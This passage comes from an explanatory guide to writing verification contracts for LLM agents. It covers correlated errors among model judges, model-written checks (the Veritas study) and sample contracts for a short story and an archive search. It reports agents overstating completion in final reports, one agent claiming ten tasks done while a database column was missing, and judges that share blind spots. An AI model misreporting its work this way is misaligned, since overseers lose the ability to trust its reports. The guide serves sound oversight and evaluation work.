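1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

That formula assumes independent errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, allows for correlated errors by giving each unfit piece of work its own probability of passing the judge. This probability is close to zero for most pieces and large for a few. The correlation between two verdicts on the same unfit piece measures how unequal these probabilities are.

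To apply this model to a run, we assume that all its drafts have the same chance of being falsely accepted. With an average chance of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.3, a value Han uses as an illustration, about 25 percent of runs end in a false acceptance, compared with 64 percent if errors were independent. Correlation lowers the rate because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

It has the opposite effect on a final check. Suppose that another judge, who also wrongly accepts 5 percent of unfit work on average, reads whatever the first one accepts, and that a refusal ends the run:

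| The first judge's errors | No final check | Final check with the same blind spots | Final check with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 64% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Correlated (0.3) | 25% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Always the same on every draft in a run | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

If the first judge always repeats its verdict, asking it again doesn't help, but an independent judge still catches 95 percent of what the first one let through. However, if each refusal sends the agent back to work, the final judge also has to check repeatedly. The 3.2 percent in the first row then rises to about 4.9 percent, so the contract should limit how often work can be sent back.

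Measurements suggest that a judge often repeats its errors when asked again, and that different judges share many errors. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91 percent of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that when a small judge was confidently wrong, large language models gave the same wrong answer in 96 percent of verdicts, compared with the 50 percent expected from their general habits. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

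Han therefore recommends using a different kind of check rather than adding more of the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly says that a judge helps most when it reads evidence the worker didn't use. Two models that rely on the same outdated source will give the same wrong answer.

The editor can estimate the correlation by having the judge assess each unfit story in the test set twice. If it accepts 5 percent of them each time and 1.7 percent both times, the correlation is

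(0.017 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3

She would need hundreds of unfit stories for a precise figure, but even a small test can show that the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

### What happens when models write the checks

Writing and testing a contract takes a lot of work, so a model could write the checks instead. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for this. The model sees the task but no solution. It also receives a list of the evidence the check can read, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as law and banking, and nine principles for writing checks, such as accepting correct work in an unexpected form.

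The researchers compared the resulting checks with official ones on solutions whose correctness they had established first. They measured agreement with kappa and counted a missing verdict as an error. All the harnesses in this comparison used the same model, GLM-5.2:

| Tasks | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Repairs to Python programs | 0.72 | 0.69 |
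| Scientific computing | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Command-line work | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The leads are small. Zhang and colleagues ran each setup once for this comparison, and two runs of the same setup differed by 0.04 in one case and 0.08 in another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own Codex did better than Veritas on all three task sets where the researchers could compare them.

The more useful result for a commissioner is that the checks rejected valid work more often than they accepted invalid work. On the command-line tasks, Veritas's checks rejected 97 percent of submissions from agents that had done nothing, but accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with 19 models, whose checks rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid work but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid work. Three people worked on both studies, so the results aren't fully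 independent.

In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, around nine in ten false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Some of the models had tested a check only on solutions that shared its mistaken assumptions, and others had never confirmed that any correct solution passed. A commissioner can detect a contract that rejects everything by testing it on one good piece of work.

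More criteria also made some checks worse. When the researchers removed the nine principles but kept the extra information, the model wrote more conditions and rejected correct work more often, so agreement on the customer service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

Checks written by people tended to make the opposite mistake of passing incomplete work. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with hand-written checks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with part of it removed.

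Most of these tasks have a definite right answer, but three parts of the study are closer to open-ended work. One is LLMBar, where the check has to pick which of two responses people preferred. Veritas was right on 92 percent of 75 pairs, but the model had read both responses before writing the check, so this tests a judge more than a contract written in advance.

The second is MCP-Atlas, where a model judge compares written answers with a list of facts. The researchers examined its official judge and didn't use it to score Veritas. Given identical input twice, the judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks, and on 47 tasks it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently. A judge applying an editor's contract could just as easily reject a good story because of its wording.

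The third is a single task about proteins, whose answer nobody could work out from the supplied data. Two other harnesses required an exact match to a guessed answer, so they rejected the correct one. Veritas checked only the answer's form and gave the right verdict on all seven test submissions. However, none of the seven was a well-formed but wrong answer, which its checks would probably have accepted.

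### A contract for the short story

The following contract combines the methods described so far for Task B:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An original story that the fiction editor accepts for the magazine |
| Minimum conditions | A script confirms that the story has 2,700 to 3,000 words and a complete last sentence, contains no remarks such as "Here is your story", and copies no sentence from a back issue |
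| Judges | Judge 1 comes from a different company than the agent. Judge 2 comes from a third company and doesn't see earlier drafts or comments. The editor makes the final decision |
| Form of judgement | Each judge compares the draft with the weakest story in the last issue, once in each order. The draft must win both times, and neither judge may find a serious contradiction. A judge that reports one must quote the passages that clash |
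| Stopping rule | The agent writes openings for three different premises, and the editor chooses one. It then writes up to ten drafts. The run ends when a draft passes both judges, when Judge 2 refuses a third draft, or after the tenth draft |
| Amendments | Only the editor may change the criteria, after reading the openings or a delivered draft. The agent and the judges may suggest changes. The judges reassess old drafts under the new criteria |
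| Final report | What ended the run, how many drafts each judge refused, every fault that the agent or a judge noticed and the agent left in, any historical detail nobody checked, and the fact that the editor hasn't yet accepted the story |

The script checks that the last sentence is complete and that the draft contains no remarks outside the story. Both checks follow *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where a draft fails if either a simple rule or a model finds a violation. Judges compare the stories in both orders because they can favour whichever story they read first.

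The agent is asked to admit failures in its final report because agents' admissions of failure are more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their actions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69 percent of unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved, most often by treating unfinished requirements as complete.

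The report has to list every fault the agent noticed, including any it decided didn't matter. In three of the failed tasks that Li and colleagues inspected, the agent saw a discrepancy, blamed it on something other than its own work, and stopped.

In the test set, the script would reject a story that breaks off mid-sentence. It would accept one that is missing its last scene, because the text still ends with a full stop. The judges have to catch that one. They may also catch the problem with the brother who can't swim, and the editor can check their objection in a minute by reading the quoted passages.

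The dull stories are the hardest part of the test. A judge that overrates machine-written prose, as Tutone and colleagues' judge did, could rate the agent's dull draft above the weakest published story, and a second model might do the same. If the judges accept many of these drafts, the editor should change the judges before she uses the contract.

If each judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of unfit drafts and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unfit drafts passes both is about 2 percent. The chance is higher if the judges tend to miss the same flaws, but the damage is small because the editor reads the story before printing it and loses only fifteen minutes.

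False rejections may do her more harm, since she never sees the drafts that the judges reject. If one draft in five is fit, as in the earlier stopping example, and the judges reject half of the fit drafts, the share of runs that reach ten drafts with none accepted rises from 11 to 35 percent. When a run ends with nothing accepted, she should read the best-scoring rejected draft before concluding that the agent failed.

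### A contract for the archive

Task C needs a different contract, because the commissioner can't see what the report leaves out:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A report of up to 20 finds from the town's 2,000 letters |
| Minimum conditions | Software confirms that every quotation matches its letter and that the agent opened at least 400 letters chosen at random. A judge confirms that no find appears in the published history and that no more than four concern the same subject |
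| Judges | A model from another company, with access to the whole archive and the record of opened letters, and then the town's historian |
| Form of judgement | For each find, the model reads the cited letters and a few uncited ones by the same people from the following years. It answers "supported", "contradicted" or "can't tell". The historian marks the finds worth following up |
| Stopping rule | The agent reads random batches of 100 letters and may follow trails between them. It stops after eight batches in a row without a supported find, when it has read every letter, or when it has spent $300 |
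| Amendments | The commissioner may add or drop subjects after an interim report on the first 400 letters. Later changes require a new run |
| Final report | Which letters the agent didn't open or couldn't read, what it looked for without success, which finds the judge couldn't support, and the fact that other important letters may remain |

Software, rather than the agent, should count the empty batches. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents often kept querying a source after recognising that its results were useless, and rarely answered even after judging five results useless. When agents were told their budget, they stopped at the deadline instead.

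An earlier calculation put the break-even point at one find in every four batches. A rule based on that figure, stopping after four empty batches in a row, could end the run too early because the agent checks it after every batch. Suppose that half of all batches contain a find, which is well above the break-even point. Over 20 batches, the agent would still have a 48 percent chance of meeting four empty ones in a row. The chance of meeting eight in a row is less than 3 percent.

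To test this contract, the commissioner needs different kinds of reports. She might include one that is varied and accurate, one that is accurate but mostly about the weather, one based on only 200 letters, and one with a persuasive error. In the last, the agent quotes a letter thanking a grain merchant for paying for the bridge, but a letter from the following year says he never sent the money.

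The minimum conditions would rule out the report based on 200 letters, and the limit on subjects would exclude most of the material about the weather. Checking the quotations wouldn't expose the error about the merchant, because the agent copied the letter correctly. The judge can find that error only by opening letters the agent didn't cite.

Planting letters in a copy of the archive would also show how much the agent itself misses, except for discoveries that nobody could have planted.

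### Contract or turn-by-turn guidance

Without a contract, the editor could read each draft herself and tell the agent what to change. If a story takes five drafts and she spends fifteen minutes reading each, that is 75 minutes, not counting the time to write comments. With the contract, she spends about six minutes on the three openings and fifteen on the delivered draft.

The contract saves her about 54 minutes per story, but she has to write and test it first. If F is the time this takes, g the time she needs to guide one story and k the time one story takes her under the contract, the contract is cheaper once the number of stories is more than

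F / (g − k)

Suppose she spends an hour writing the contract, seven hours preparing and labelling the test pieces, and five hours labelling some of them a second time. By the fifteenth story, the contract will have saved her those 13 hours. These times are guesses, but a full test probably isn't worth the time for a single story. She could instead guide the agent herself or approve the work in stages, and perhaps use the script to catch drafts of the wrong length.

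She also can't assume that one test will stay valid for years. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rate can change with the version of the agent it assesses. When the agent changes, she should at least rerun the test on some of the new version's dull drafts, which adds to the cost of the contract.

Guidance also gives better results when the editor is still working out what she wants, because she can change direction after any draft, whereas the contract allows this only at set points. But after reading a story five times, she may grow tired of it or attached to it, so a colleague who hasn't seen it should read the last version.

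An agent can falsely claim to have finished even when a person guides it turn by turn. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real programming sessions. In one, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature worked from end to end. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete, but when the developer used the feature, they got an error because a database column was missing. Catching the mistake this way took some effort and lost the agent some of the developer's trust. For work like the checkout page, where tests already exist, a contract can make that checking easier.

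For the archive, a short note after each batch would let the commissioner notice a surname or a place that means nothing to the agent. Twenty notes at ten minutes each would take her more than three hours, compared with perhaps an hour and a half for the interim and final reports. Most of her questions will probably come up early, so she could guide the agent through the first 400 letters and use the contract for the rest. With only one archive to explore, she could skip the full test set and just plant ten letters in a copy of it.
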